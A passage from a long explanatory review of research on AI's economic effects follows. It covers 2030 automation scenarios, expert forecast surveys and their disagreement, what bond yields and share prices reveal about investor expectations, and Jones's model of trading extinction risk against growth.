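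Their figure for unemployment depends just as much on how fast pay adjusts. They assume that in a year, cognitive wages close half the gap to the level at which everyone would be employed. With fully flexible pay, cognitive wages in the extreme scenario fall by 42 percent and only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed. With very rigid pay, wages rise by 2.8 percent and 24 percent of those workers are unemployed. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, so the 17.9 percent unemployment in the table and the fall in wages beside it are together just one of several ways the same loss could be divided between lower pay and unemployment.

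In the extreme scenario, total labour income is almost the same as without AI, while capital income is 81 percent higher. The gain to the economy is nearly three times what cognitive workers lose. Giving those workers about 9 percent of GDP, close to what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore their income and still leave everyone else more than 20 percent better off. Compensation would be harder to afford if AI replaced many people without making the work they did much cheaper. In one such case, with scarce capital and GDP only 7.2 percent higher, compensation would take 84 percent of the gain.

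### The pace of AI

Faster research contributes very little in any scenario. Even in the extreme one, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger in 2030 than without AI. Research receives the same share of GDP in the model with or without AI, so when GDP is a third larger, the research budget is too. That raises the growth of ideas from 1.67 to about 2 percent a year, but the difference has only a few years to accumulate by 2030.

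The result, which Korinek and colleagues call surprising, follows largely from how they built the model. In it, new ideas make people more productive but do not improve AI. Any self-improvement by AI is already included in the assumption about how much AI gains on each task, so the model cannot show whether feedback in research would be strong enough to produce the extreme scenario. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the web page that accompanies the paper, acknowledges that this scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. The model by Davidson and colleagues, which Korinek co-wrote, includes such feedback and can produce an explosion. The newer paper describes its estimate as probably a lower bound.

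GATE, a model that Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI published in 2025, calculates the pace of automation instead of assuming it. It is an integrated assessment model, a type that climate economists use to combine a physical process with an economy. Investors pay for chips and better algorithms, the added computing power automates more tasks, and the higher output funds more investment. Thompson and colleagues ask for this kind of model when they object to Restrepo's treatment of computing. But it requires an estimate of how much computing power each task needs, and nobody can measure that for tasks machines cannot yet do. In Epoch AI's simulations, discussed earlier, growth exceeds 20 percent a year when AI has automated 30 percent of tasks. In the extreme scenario, AI does or assists with 30 percent of human work by 2030, and growth is 15 percent.

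### What the 2030 scenarios leave out

The scenarios include no rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason they stop at 2030. Robots that could wire a house or clean a hospital would threaten the jobs whose wages rise by a third in the extreme scenario. The model also excludes catastrophic risk, policy responses, political opposition to AI, recessions and financial crises. It leaves out the further layoffs caused when people who lose their jobs spend less, so unemployment could be higher than it shows. But it also leaves out the demand created by building data centres, which could make unemployment lower.

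Anthropic sells the technology whose effects these scenarios describe, and the estimate of how much work AI already affects comes from records of how people use its Claude models. But the equations and assumptions are public, and an online tool lets anyone change the main ones. Eighteen outside economists, including Acemoglu and Moll, commented on a draft, though the company did not ask them to endorse it. Anthropic lists the criticisms it has not yet addressed. Some reviewers questioned whether occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. Some saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what is already happening.

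Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults in August 2026 what they expected of AI, and ran the answers through the model. The median result is close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent higher in 2030 than without AI and unemployment of 4.6 percent. The web page rounds these figures up to 10 and 5 percent. Only 3,259 people answered all the questions needed to calculate this, and their views differed widely, with the middle half of the GDP results ranging from 3 to 19 percent. About 30 percent of respondents expected AI to save no time, even on tasks that suit it, and 40 percent said it would never make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.

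## What do economists expect, and why do they differ from people in the AI industry?

Academic economists expect AI to improve a great deal by 2030, but expect the American economy to keep growing at about 2.5 percent a year. Some prominent people in the AI industry expect much faster growth. Moll and Imas cite Amodei, who has said AI could push growth to 10 to 15 percent a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, who has written of 30 percent or more. A 2026 survey suggests that forecasters disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about whether it will arrive. That finding describes only the people surveyed, few of whom expect growth as fast as Amodei does.

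### Who answered the survey

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, collected forecasts between October 2025 and February 2026 from 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 "superforecasters" and 401 members of the American public. Of the AI specialists, 27 worked for AI companies and 25 studied AI policy at think tanks and similar organisations. The superforecasters had been among the most accurate participants in earlier forecasting tournaments.

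The researchers looked for economists who wrote highly cited papers on AI, growth and technology, spoke at conferences, or worked at the top 100 institutions. They also invited every living winner of the Nobel Prize in economics. They chose company staff at random from firms that had built the largest or best-performing models or raised the most money. Of the 4,866 experts they invited, 147 finished the survey, about 3 percent, and 26 of those turned out not to meet the criteria.

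Only two of the 69 economists came from the group of Nobel laureates and other well-known names, so the survey is poor evidence of what the profession's most prominent members think. Respondents were also younger, less experienced and more often European than the invited group as a whole. Karger and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for experience and region, which made little difference. But these weights can't correct for interest in AI, and economists willing to spend a day on a survey about it may think differently from those who ignored the invitation.

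The survey took eight hours on average. Experts earned $100 an hour, and ten of them could win $500 for the best written explanations. These payments rewarded effort and good arguments rather than accuracy, because nobody will be able to score forecasts about 2050 for decades. The money came from Open Philanthropy, and Trammell is one of the authors.

### Three scenarios for AI in 2030

Respondents first estimated the probability that each of three scenarios would best describe AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It does years of research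 in months or days, writes books of prize-winning quality, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory.

AI counts as having an ability only if it can do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how much firms use it, so respondents had to judge how far regulation, habit or technical problems would delay its use. They then forecast the economy in each scenario and made an overall forecast that took every possibility into account.

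| | Economists | AI specialists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average chance of moderate or rapid progress | 61% | 62% | 55% | 59% |
| Median chance of rapid progress | 10% | 15% | 10% | 19% |
| *Median overall forecasts* | | | | |
| GDP growth a year, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| GDP growth a year, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| *Median forecasts if progress is rapid* | | | | |
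| GDP growth a year, 2025–2029 | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| GDP growth a year, 2045–2049 | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 55% | 54% | 55% | 58% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth, 2050 | 80% | 80% | 75% | 80% |

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. Their overall forecast of 2.5 percent is higher than most official and private forecasts, which are mostly close to 2 percent for the next few years. Karger and colleagues found two published projections for the late 2040s, of 1.3 and 1.6 percent. So economists expect AI to help, but by about a percentage point at most.

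Economists can consistently expect much progress in AI and little in the economy because they expect similar growth in all three scenarios. Their median growth forecasts for 2025 to 2029 are 2.0 percent if AI progress is slow, 2.6 percent if it is moderate and 3.3 percent if it is rapid. Weighting these by the average probability of each scenario gives 2.5 percent.

Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, is now about 62 percent. Economists expect it to fall to 59 percent by 2050 if AI progress is slow, mostly because the population is ageing. If progress is rapid, they expect it to fall to 55 percent, which would mean roughly 10 million fewer people in work than in the slow scenario. They expect unemployment of only 6 percent in the rapid scenario, since people who have stopped looking for a job do not count as unemployed. AI specialists expect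 8 percent. They also expect lower household incomes than economists do, despite much faster growth, because they think less of the gain will go to workers.

People with similar forecasts favour quite different policies. Seventy-two percent of economists support paying for displaced workers to retrain. Fourteen percent support guaranteeing everyone a job, compared with 57 percent of the public.

### Why so little growth from such capable AI?

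The economists' forecast for the rapid scenario is hard to reconcile with most models of automation. At the growth rates they give, the economy in 2050 would be about 40 percent larger than in the slow scenario. The weak-link formula with an elasticity of 0.5 gives the same increase if AI makes the tasks that account for 29 percent of the economy free and the workers it replaces do not move to other tasks. With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, the share would have to be 55 percent. Yet in the rapid scenario, machines can do most work better than people by 2030, and firms have 20 more years to put them to use.

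Economists most often explained their forecasts by pointing to slow adoption. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others mentioned shortages of power and chips, the time it takes to build data centres, trade wars, and an ageing population. Some doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

These are good reasons to expect a delay, but weaker reasons to expect growth of only 3.5 percent in the late 2040s, when much of the delay should be over. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have relied too heavily on past data, which the survey displayed prominently beside each question. Economists may also have found it hard to imagine the rapid scenario in full, and so made forecasts for a milder one.

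### The tails, and extinction

Median forecasts leave out much of the disagreement. In the rapid scenario, the typical economist saw an 80 percent chance that growth would be between 1 and 7 percent a year in the late 2040s. A quarter of the AI specialists gave a central forecast of 10 percent or more, while only a quarter of economists gave one above 4.5 percent.

Forecasts for work extend to more extreme outcomes. Karger and colleagues combined the economists' answers for the rapid scenario and found about a one in seven chance that labor force participation in 2050 would be below 45 percent. A quarter of the superforecasters saw at least a one in ten chance that it would be 15 percent or lower, which would mean paid work had largely disappeared.

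*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, where several of the researchers work, reports that some economists themselves raised existential risk from AI, the collapse of society, or war as threats to growth in their explanations. Some respondents with the highest growth forecasts wrote that American GDP might stop being a useful measure, because the economy might expand into space or the United States might no longer exist.

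These remarks show that some economists have thought about extinction, but not how likely they think it is. Respondents to the survey gave three forecasts of growth rates, the lowest of which they thought had a 10 percent chance of being too high. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 5 percent could therefore give almost the same three numbers as someone who put it at zero. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute has since asked a separate panel how likely it is that a disaster will kill more than 10 percent of the world's population, either from any cause or directly because of AI. That threshold is still much lower than extinction.

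### The Clark Center's polls

Economists express similar views on growth in other polls. In 2025 the University of Chicago's Clark Center asked its panels of prominent American and European economists whether AI would substantially raise the growth of income per person over the next ten years. In the Center's *AI and Growth*, which gives more weight to confident answers, 46 percent of the American panel agreed, 47 percent were uncertain and 8 percent disagreed. The European results were almost the same.

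The question did not define "substantially", so agreeing with it may imply only a small increase. Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, agreed because he thought productivity growth would more likely than not rise by half a percentage point or more, which is far short of tripling it. Syverson also agreed, adding that official figures would probably understate the gains at first. Acemoglu disagreed because applications that could raise productivity that much "aren't around yet" and organisations would take time to adopt them. He was less sure about the longer run. He answered "uncertain" in a separate Kent Clark Center poll, *AI and Productivity Growth*, when asked whether ten years of using AI would raise growth over the following two decades.

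### Measuring the disagreement

Economists could disagree about growth because they expect different levels of AI progress or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. To separate the two, Karger and colleagues combined the economists' forecasts into one distribution and divided up its variance, a measure of spread. They treated the slow and moderate scenarios as one.

Imagine picking a scenario at random according to its probability, then an economist, and then a growth rate from the range that this economist considers possible in that scenario. If $Y$ is the growth rate, $R$ the scenario and $I$ the economist, the variance is

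$$V(Y) = E[V(Y\mid R,I)] + E\big[V(E[Y\mid R,I]\mid R)\big] + V(E[Y\mid R]) .$$

The first term is each economist's uncertainty about what would happen in a given scenario, and the second is disagreement between economists about what would happen in it. The third comes from the difference between scenarios, and it can be divided into uncertainty about which scenario will occur and disagreement about how likely each is.

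| Share of the variance in economists' forecasts | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about the outcome in each scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome in each scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about how likely each scenario is | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

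Most of the spread in economists' growth forecasts reflects uncertainty rather than disagreement. Where economists do disagree, differing views about AI's effects account for more than 50 times as much of the variance as differing views about the chance of rapid AI progress. The same pattern holds for AI specialists, superforecasters and the public.

The last row is so small partly because of how the method works. It equals

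$$(m_R - m_S)^2 \times V(p),$$

where $m_R$ and $m_S$ are average growth in the rapid scenario and in the other two combined, and $V(p)$ is the variance in the probabilities that economists gave to rapid progress. Economists do disagree about those probabilities, with a quarter of them at 7 percent or less and another quarter at 20 percent or more. But they think rapid progress would add only about one percentage point to growth by 2030, so the disagreement hardly affects their forecasts. If they thought it would add about seven points, and nothing else changed, disagreement about AI would matter as much as disagreement about its effects.

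A made-up example in the paper's appendix illustrates this. One forecaster gives rapid progress a 40 percent chance and expects it to bring 8 percent growth, while another gives it a 10 percent chance and expects 6 percent growth. Without rapid progress, both expect about 2 percent growth. Disagreement about the chance of rapid progress accounts for 11 percent of the variance in this example, and disagreement about growth within the scenarios accounts for only 3 percent.

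### Cunningham's compendium

Cunningham reached the opposite conclusion based on 14 published estimates. In a passage that Karger and colleagues quote, he writes, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." By economics he means questions such as how fast firms adopt AI and how easily its services can replace human ones. The table shows nine of the 14 estimates.

| Estimate | Extra growth, points a year | Basis |
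|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.07 | AI does 4.6% of tasks |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025 | 0.15 | AI affects 10–15% of GDP |
| International Monetary Fund, 2025 (Europe) | 0.2 | Acemoglu's method, over five years |
| European Central Bank, 2025 (euro area) | 0.29 | Acemoglu's method |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 1.5 | AI could replace up to a quarter of current work |
| Bank for International Settlements, 2024 | 2.5 | Takes its productivity boost from earlier estimates |
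| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2023 | 2.8 | AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive |
| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | 18 | Full automation within 20 years |
| Epoch AI's GATE model, 2025 | 30 | Full automation within decades |

The last two figures are for total growth, but they are so large that this makes little difference. They are also the only two of the 14 above 3 points, and both come from models in which machines eventually do everything. On this evidence Cunningham has a strong case, because growth is enormous in the models that assume full automation but not in those that assume limited AI.

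But these two entries are scenarios, not forecasts. Ege Erdil, the lead author of GATE, said he did not personally expect 30 percent growth in the United States over the next ten years. The other entries are not independent, since several use Acemoglu's formula and the Bank for International Settlements based its assumption partly on the Goldman Sachs estimate. Some of the differences among these lower figures are economic. Aghion and Bunel, for example, estimated a much larger gain than Acemoglu partly because they expected AI to be profitable in more of the tasks it can do.

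The two conclusions can both be right, because they answer different questions. Cunningham compared calculations that used different assumptions about AI, so those differences were bound to explain much of the gap. Karger and colleagues gave everyone the same descriptions of AI and still found plenty of disagreement. Most of the economists they surveyed did not forecast explosive growth even when asked to assume very capable AI, which refutes the stronger claim that believing in such AI would be enough to change their forecasts to explosive growth. The economists and AI specialists also gave similar chances of rapid AI progress, but their median forecasts for growth in that scenario in the late 2040s differ by 1.8 percentage points, so the disagreement between these two groups is mostly about economics.

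However, the survey's scenarios describe AI only in 2030, so respondents had to imagine the next 20 years of progress for themselves. Some of their disagreement about 2050 is therefore probably about how AI will progress after 2030. That could explain why disagreement within scenarios rises from 12 percent of the variance in participation forecasts for 2030 to 40 percent for 2050. The growth forecasts for 2030 have a different problem, since they cover 2025 to 2029, mostly before AI would reach the level described.

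Respondents may also have interpreted the same scenario differently. Each scenario combines progress in office work and robotics, and Karger and colleagues found that people who departed from the description usually assumed AI would improve faster at thinking and robots would improve more slowly. Less capable robots would leave more weak links, and so reduce growth.

### AI progress since the survey

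In software, AI has probably already passed the survey's slow scenario for 2030, judging by how heavily the company studied by He and colleagues relies on AI. It is much less clear that robots have made similar progress.

Economists may have been changing their minds before the survey closed. In February 2026 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of specialists whom the Forecasting Research Institute questions every month, answered a shorter version of it. The panel's median economist gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, compared with 10 percent in the main survey, and slow progress a 25 percent chance, compared with 40 percent. The panel has different members, so changes of opinion may not explain all of the difference. Its economists forecast the same 2.5 percent growth for 2025 to 2029 as in the main survey, but 3.0 percent rather than 2.5 for the late 2040s.

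Expecting faster progress in AI would not by itself change economists' growth forecasts in the main survey by much. If they ruled out the slow scenario and divided its probability between the other two in proportion, their forecast for 2025 to 2029 would rise only from 2.5 to 2.8 percent. To expect much faster growth, they would have to change their minds about how capable AI affects an economy. The next few years will provide some evidence. If AI reaches the moderate scenario by 2030, growth well above the 2.6 percent that economists expect in that case would mean they had underestimated its effects, while growth near 2 percent would make their doubts about adoption look justified.

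## Do financial markets expect transformative AI?

Investors are probably not confident that transformative AI will arrive within the next few decades. Standard theory implies that long-term real interest rates would be several times as high as they are if investors were sure of explosive growth or extinction. But investors could give these outcomes a 10% chance with very little effect on 30-year rates. Bond yields have tended to fall when AI companies released new models, which is hard to explain with the simplest version of the theory.

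### Why interest rates should rise

Under the Ramsey rule, people who expect to be much richer save less, which pushes interest rates up. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that people who expect to die soon would also save less, with the same effect. They consider two extreme cases, growth in world GDP above 30 percent a year and human extinction. Real interest rates should rise if investors expect either one, so an economist can check those rates for signs that investors expect transformative AI without knowing which outcome they expect.

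Under the rule $r = \delta + \gamma g$, with $\delta$ at 1 percent and $\gamma$ at 1, a rise in growth from 2 to 30 percent a year would raise the real interest rate from 3 to 31 percent. The rate on a 30-year bond is roughly the average of the short-term rates expected over its life. If investors were certain that growth would stay at 2 percent for 15 years and then jump to 30 percent, the 30-year rate would be about 17 percent today. The risk of extinction adds to $\delta$, so a 5 percent chance each year would raise the rate by about 5 percentage points.

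Chow and colleagues test the link between real interest rates and growth mainly with inflation-linked government bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real yields tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They also found, using surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries, that when forecasters raised their estimate of growth over the next decade by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. At that ratio, a jump in expected growth from 2 to 30 percent would still raise real rates by about 15 points.

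But that jump is far outside the data. Chow and colleagues dropped cases in which growth forecasts moved by more than half a point between surveys. Changes in expected growth also explain at most a tenth of the changes in real rates, and the link seems to vary over time. Econbrowser's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* reports that American professional forecasts of productivity growth and of real rates moved in opposite directions before 2010 and together from 2011.

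Most of the evidence on mortality comes from studies of individuals. People in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. Among people with the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, those who learned of it early were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but they do not show how a shared risk of extinction would affect interest rates.

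### Real yields in 2026

The 30-year US real interest rate was 2.75 percent on 31 March 2026, according to Basil Halperin, one of the three economists (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). That was the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the historical range. With the values of $\delta$ and $\gamma$ used above, it corresponds to expected growth of 1.75 percent a year.

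Long-term rates have risen by 3 to 4 percentage points since their pandemic low, and Halperin thinks the main reason is probably that central banks were fighting inflation. Borrowing to build data centres has probably also contributed, and he mentions a single Meta bond issue of about $27 billion. Ageing populations and longer retirements also affect how much people save, and investors in long-term bonds want compensation for not knowing where rates will go. Halperin therefore treats the argument as a "gut check" on extreme forecasts. He thinks markets would react strongly to expected growth of 10 percent or more, but that expected growth of 5 percent would be hard to detect. The same would be true of Moll and Imas's baseline of 4 to 5 percent.

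A modest probability of an extreme outcome is also hard to detect. Take a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years. If people are by then 50 times richer, or extinct, the payment will be worth almost nothing to them, so buyers today value the bond only for the cases in which neither happens. If the chance of an extreme outcome is $p$, the price falls by about the fraction $p$, and the annual yield rises by

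$$\frac{-\ln(1-p)}{T},$$

where $T$ is the number of years until the bond pays.

| Chance of an extreme outcome before the bond pays | Rise in 10-year yield, points | Rise in 30-year yield, points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 25% | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 23.0 | 7.7 |

The figures are exact for extinction but are upper limits for explosive growth, which affects yields less if it begins shortly before the bond matures. A 10 percent chance within 30 years would raise the 30-year yield by less than half a percentage point, about a tenth of the rise since the pandemic. The same chance within ten years would raise the 10-year yield by up to one percentage point. Real yields are therefore good evidence that investors do not confidently expect explosive growth soon, but they are little help in judging whether investors put the chance over 30 years at 2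 percent or 20 percent.

### Bond yields around model releases

Changes in yields over a few weeks depend less on slow forces such as ageing. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied how American government bond yields changed around major AI releases. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They tracked yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after it, using a regression to separate releases that came close together. They repeated this with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years to see how often chance would produce a change as large.

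Bond yields fell around the release of new AI models, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and the decline lasted about six weeks. Much of it came in the two or three weeks before the release, perhaps because outside testers already had the model. The declines were concentrated around 17 releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected general AI sooner. For those, the probability of such a large change by chance was 0.7 percent within 15 trading days either side of the release, and 4 percent in the longer window, after allowing for the number of bonds tested. Yields did not change significantly around the other 13 releases.

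The result depends on a small number of releases. Leaving out any one makes little difference, but leaving out some combinations of two or three makes the result statistically insignificant. However, Andrews and Farboodi also found falling yields in an earlier version of the paper that covered only 2023 and 2024, and yields fell in a separate analysis of the 2025 releases. Bond investors therefore appear to respond to AI news, but it is much less clear what they infer from it.

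If good news about AI made investors expect explosive growth or extinction, yields should have risen. In the simplest model, with $\gamma$ at 2, the average release lowered either investors' forecast of consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or their estimate of the annual chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or an economy of unlimited plenty) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, these declines total 1.47 and 2.93 points.

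Neither total is believable. The first would eliminate most of normal growth, yet American forecasters raised their estimate of productivity growth from 1.3 to 1.8 percent during the same period, according to Econbrowser. The second is possible only if investors initially saw at least a 2.93 percent annual chance of an extreme outcome. That chance alone should have kept real rates near 3 percent, but the ten-year real rate was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022.

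In an October 2025 newspaper article, Andrews and Farboodi still leaned towards the pessimistic reading, writing that investors seemed "unconvinced that AI will generate sustained or widespread growth". In their 2026 version, they say the data are not enough to tell this explanation from several others.

One explanation is that the people who buy safe bonds do not expect to share in the gains. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, in which AI raises growth from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Bond buyers who expect AI to cut their wages have more reason to save, even if the economy is booming. In an earlier paper, Maresca predicted much higher rates, and the newsletter Blockworks quotes him as saying that the two "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities".

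In Ricardo Caballero's more optimistic explanation, AI makes wealthy investors richer, they save much of the gain, and the extra saving lowers interest rates. Howard Kung and two co-authors suggest that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Their explanation has less support, since the cost of insuring against a US government default barely changed around the releases.

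None of these explanations explores why yields failed to rise after disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that those releases were not really bad news. Metaculus users' estimate of the chance of human-level AI by 2040 still rose after them, by an average of 0.5 percentage points, compared with 1.3 after the other releases.

### Why share prices are a poorer test

The high share prices of AI companies are harder to interpret than bond yields as evidence of what investors expect, even though they may seem more direct. Chow and colleagues give several reasons. Extinction would make shares worthless, so fear of it could offset the effect of hopes for large profits on share prices. Even if AI goes well, governments might seize the profits, or the winning company might not be listed on a stock exchange.

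Faster growth can also lower share prices, because investors discount future profits at a higher interest rate. If dividends grow at the same rate as consumption, the price of a share is $1/(r-g)$ times its dividend. With $\delta$ at 1 percent and $\gamma$ at 2, growth of 2 percent gives an interest rate of 5 percent and a price of 33 times the dividend. Growth of 10 percent gives an interest rate of 21 percent and a price of 9 times the dividend. If $\gamma$ is 1, the higher interest rate exactly offsets the faster growth in dividends, and the price does not change.

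High prices for AI shares could even reflect fear of AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) proposes that people buy the shares as insurance against losing their income. AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper from an outline by Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board. In a preface he wrote himself, Chen warns that the proposition about when households would block AI is incorrect as written, but the results on share prices come from a separate proposition.

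In the model, a singularity raises total consumption by 50 percent but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 25 percent less. With $\gamma$ at 4, an extra dollar is then worth about three times as much to the household. AI companies' dividends also more than triple, which makes their shares valuable when the household needs money. These shares insure the household only partially because founders and early investors own much of the AI industry privately, and the household cannot buy their stakes.

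| Annual chance of a singularity | Chance that it causes extinction | Price of AI shares, multiple of dividend | Price of other shares, multiple of dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

A 1 percent annual chance is enough to make AI shares twice as expensive as other shares, relative to dividends. The possibility of extinction narrows the gap, because AI shares provide no insurance if everyone is dead.

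The same motive would make people want safe bonds. With the model's figures and no extinction risk, a 1 percent annual chance of a singularity would lower the safe interest rate by more than two percentage points. This fits the fall in yields around AI releases. But news that made a singularity more likely should also have raised the price of AI shares, and Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in Nvidia's share price. Chen's idea shows that AI shares can be expensive even if investors aren't optimistic, but there is little direct evidence for it.

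### From prices to beliefs

Even if the theory is right, prices might not reflect what the best-informed investors believe. Suppose a trader expects explosive growth in 15 years and bets against 30-year inflation-linked bonds. If other investors came to agree and the yield rose from 2.75 to 5.75 percent, a bond that makes a single payment at maturity would lose about 59 percent of its value, and she would profit greatly. But she might have to pay to keep the bet open for ten years, and if she managed a fund, her clients would probably leave long before then. A few well-informed traders may therefore be unable to correct the price.

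Chow and colleagues reply that their argument holds even if most people are short-sighted, as long as financial markets look ahead. Halperin told the Mercatus Center that share prices depend on profits 10 or 20 years away. As an example, he cited a fall in shares in February 2026 that some people blamed on an essay. The essay, written as if in June 2028, described AI destroying office jobs and consumer spending. If the essay did cause the fall, investors care about the distant future. But Halperin was not convinced by its economics, so the episode is weak evidence that investors judge the future well.

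Bets on extinction are harder still, since nobody could collect the winnings. Rates could rise without such bets, because people who expected to die could spend their savings. However, they can spend only what they own or can borrow, so a small group of believers would hardly affect a market as large as the one for government debt. Other traders would have little to gain by following them. Low yields are therefore better evidence that most savers do not expect extinction than that informed investors think the risk is small.

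Many investors may never have considered the question. Chow and colleagues allowed for this when they first published their argument in January 2023, writing that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating it. Investors have since paid more attention. The asset manager PIMCO, for example, argues in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* that AI may lower real rates in the medium term by increasing demand for safe assets. But an investor can study AI's effect on growth closely without considering extinction.

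Another objection, from Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that "economic growth" is not one thing. If AI brings new goods that people badly want, such as treatments for ageing, extra money could remain valuable to them however rich they become, so they would have good reason to keep saving. Chow and colleagues accept that growth might not raise interest rates in this case, though the risk of extinction still would.

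AI companies' spending provides another kind of evidence. In *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) calculate how much growth would justify technology companies' investment plans. They find the plans imply high expected GDP growth, with a great deal of uncertainty. Managers who invest on this scale may know more about AI than bond investors do, but they may also be too optimistic about their own products.

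## How much risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster growth?

In economists' models, the acceptable risk of extinction ranges from almost none to one in three or more. It depends mainly on how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and on how much a year of life is worth. If AI also helped people live much longer, far larger risks could be acceptable, at least on some views of whose lives count. Other economists reply that growth may make extinction less likely, because richer societies can spend more on safety.

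### When to stop using a dangerous technology

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones asks when society should keep using an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. He gives the full derivation in the working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023).

Suppose people use the AI for $T$ years. Consumption per person grows at rate $g$, and each year brings a probability $\delta$ of extinction. (Earlier sections used $\delta$ for the discount rate.) The chance of surviving is $e^{-\delta T}$, and survivors consume $c = c_0e^{gT}$ from then on. Expected well-being is therefore proportional to

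$$e^{-\delta T}\,u(c_0e^{gT}) .$$

Jones assumes for simplicity that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, so $T$ in effect measures how far society pushes the technology. Future generations count in this model, but population size and the discount rate multiply the gain and the loss equally, so neither affects the best choice of $T$.

Using the AI for one more year puts $u(c)$ at risk with probability $\delta$. It also raises consumption by a fraction $g$, which adds $g\,c\,u'(c)$ to well-being, where $u'(c)$ is the value of one more unit of consumption. The best stopping point is where the two are equal:

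$$v(c) = \frac{u(c)}{c\,u'(c)} = \frac{g}{\delta} .$$

Here $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones starts from a value of a statistical life of $10 million for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left, or $250,000 per year of life. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is now worth about six years of consumption.

With $g$ at 10 percent and $\delta$ at 1 percent, people should use the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How much richer they must be by then depends on relative risk aversion, $\gamma$. With today's consumption set to 1, the utility function introduced earlier gives

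$$v(c) = 6 + \ln c \quad (\gamma = 1), \qquad v(c) = 7c - 1 \quad (\gamma = 2).$$

When $\gamma$ is 1, $\ln c$ has to reach 4, so consumption has to rise 55-fold. That takes 40 years at 10 percent growth, and the chance of extinction in that time is $1 - e^{-0.4}$, or 33 percent. When $\gamma$ is 2, consumption has to rise only to 11/7, or 1.57, times its present level, which takes four and a half years.

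| γ | Years of AI | Final consumption, multiple of today's | Chance of extinction | Certain rise in consumption that would be equally good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% | 102% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% | 9% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% | 5% |

The first four columns agree with Jones's results, and the last follows from the same formula. When $\gamma$ is 1, utility has no upper limit, so people have reason to keep accepting the risk for a long time. When $\gamma$ is 2, a 57 percent rise in consumption provides more than a third of all the well-being that extra consumption could ever add, so people soon have little more to gain from taking risks. Even the bolder choice looks less attractive in the last column, where a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for 55 times the consumption is only about as good as a safe doubling.

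The result is also very sensitive to the risk. If $\delta$ is 2 percent instead of 1, the ratio $g/\delta$ falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so people should not use the AI at all, whatever their $\gamma$ in the table. The answer changes at an annual risk of 1.67 percent. Jones calls his two values for the risk "completely made up", so the model is a way to think about the decision, not a recommendation to run AI for 40 years.

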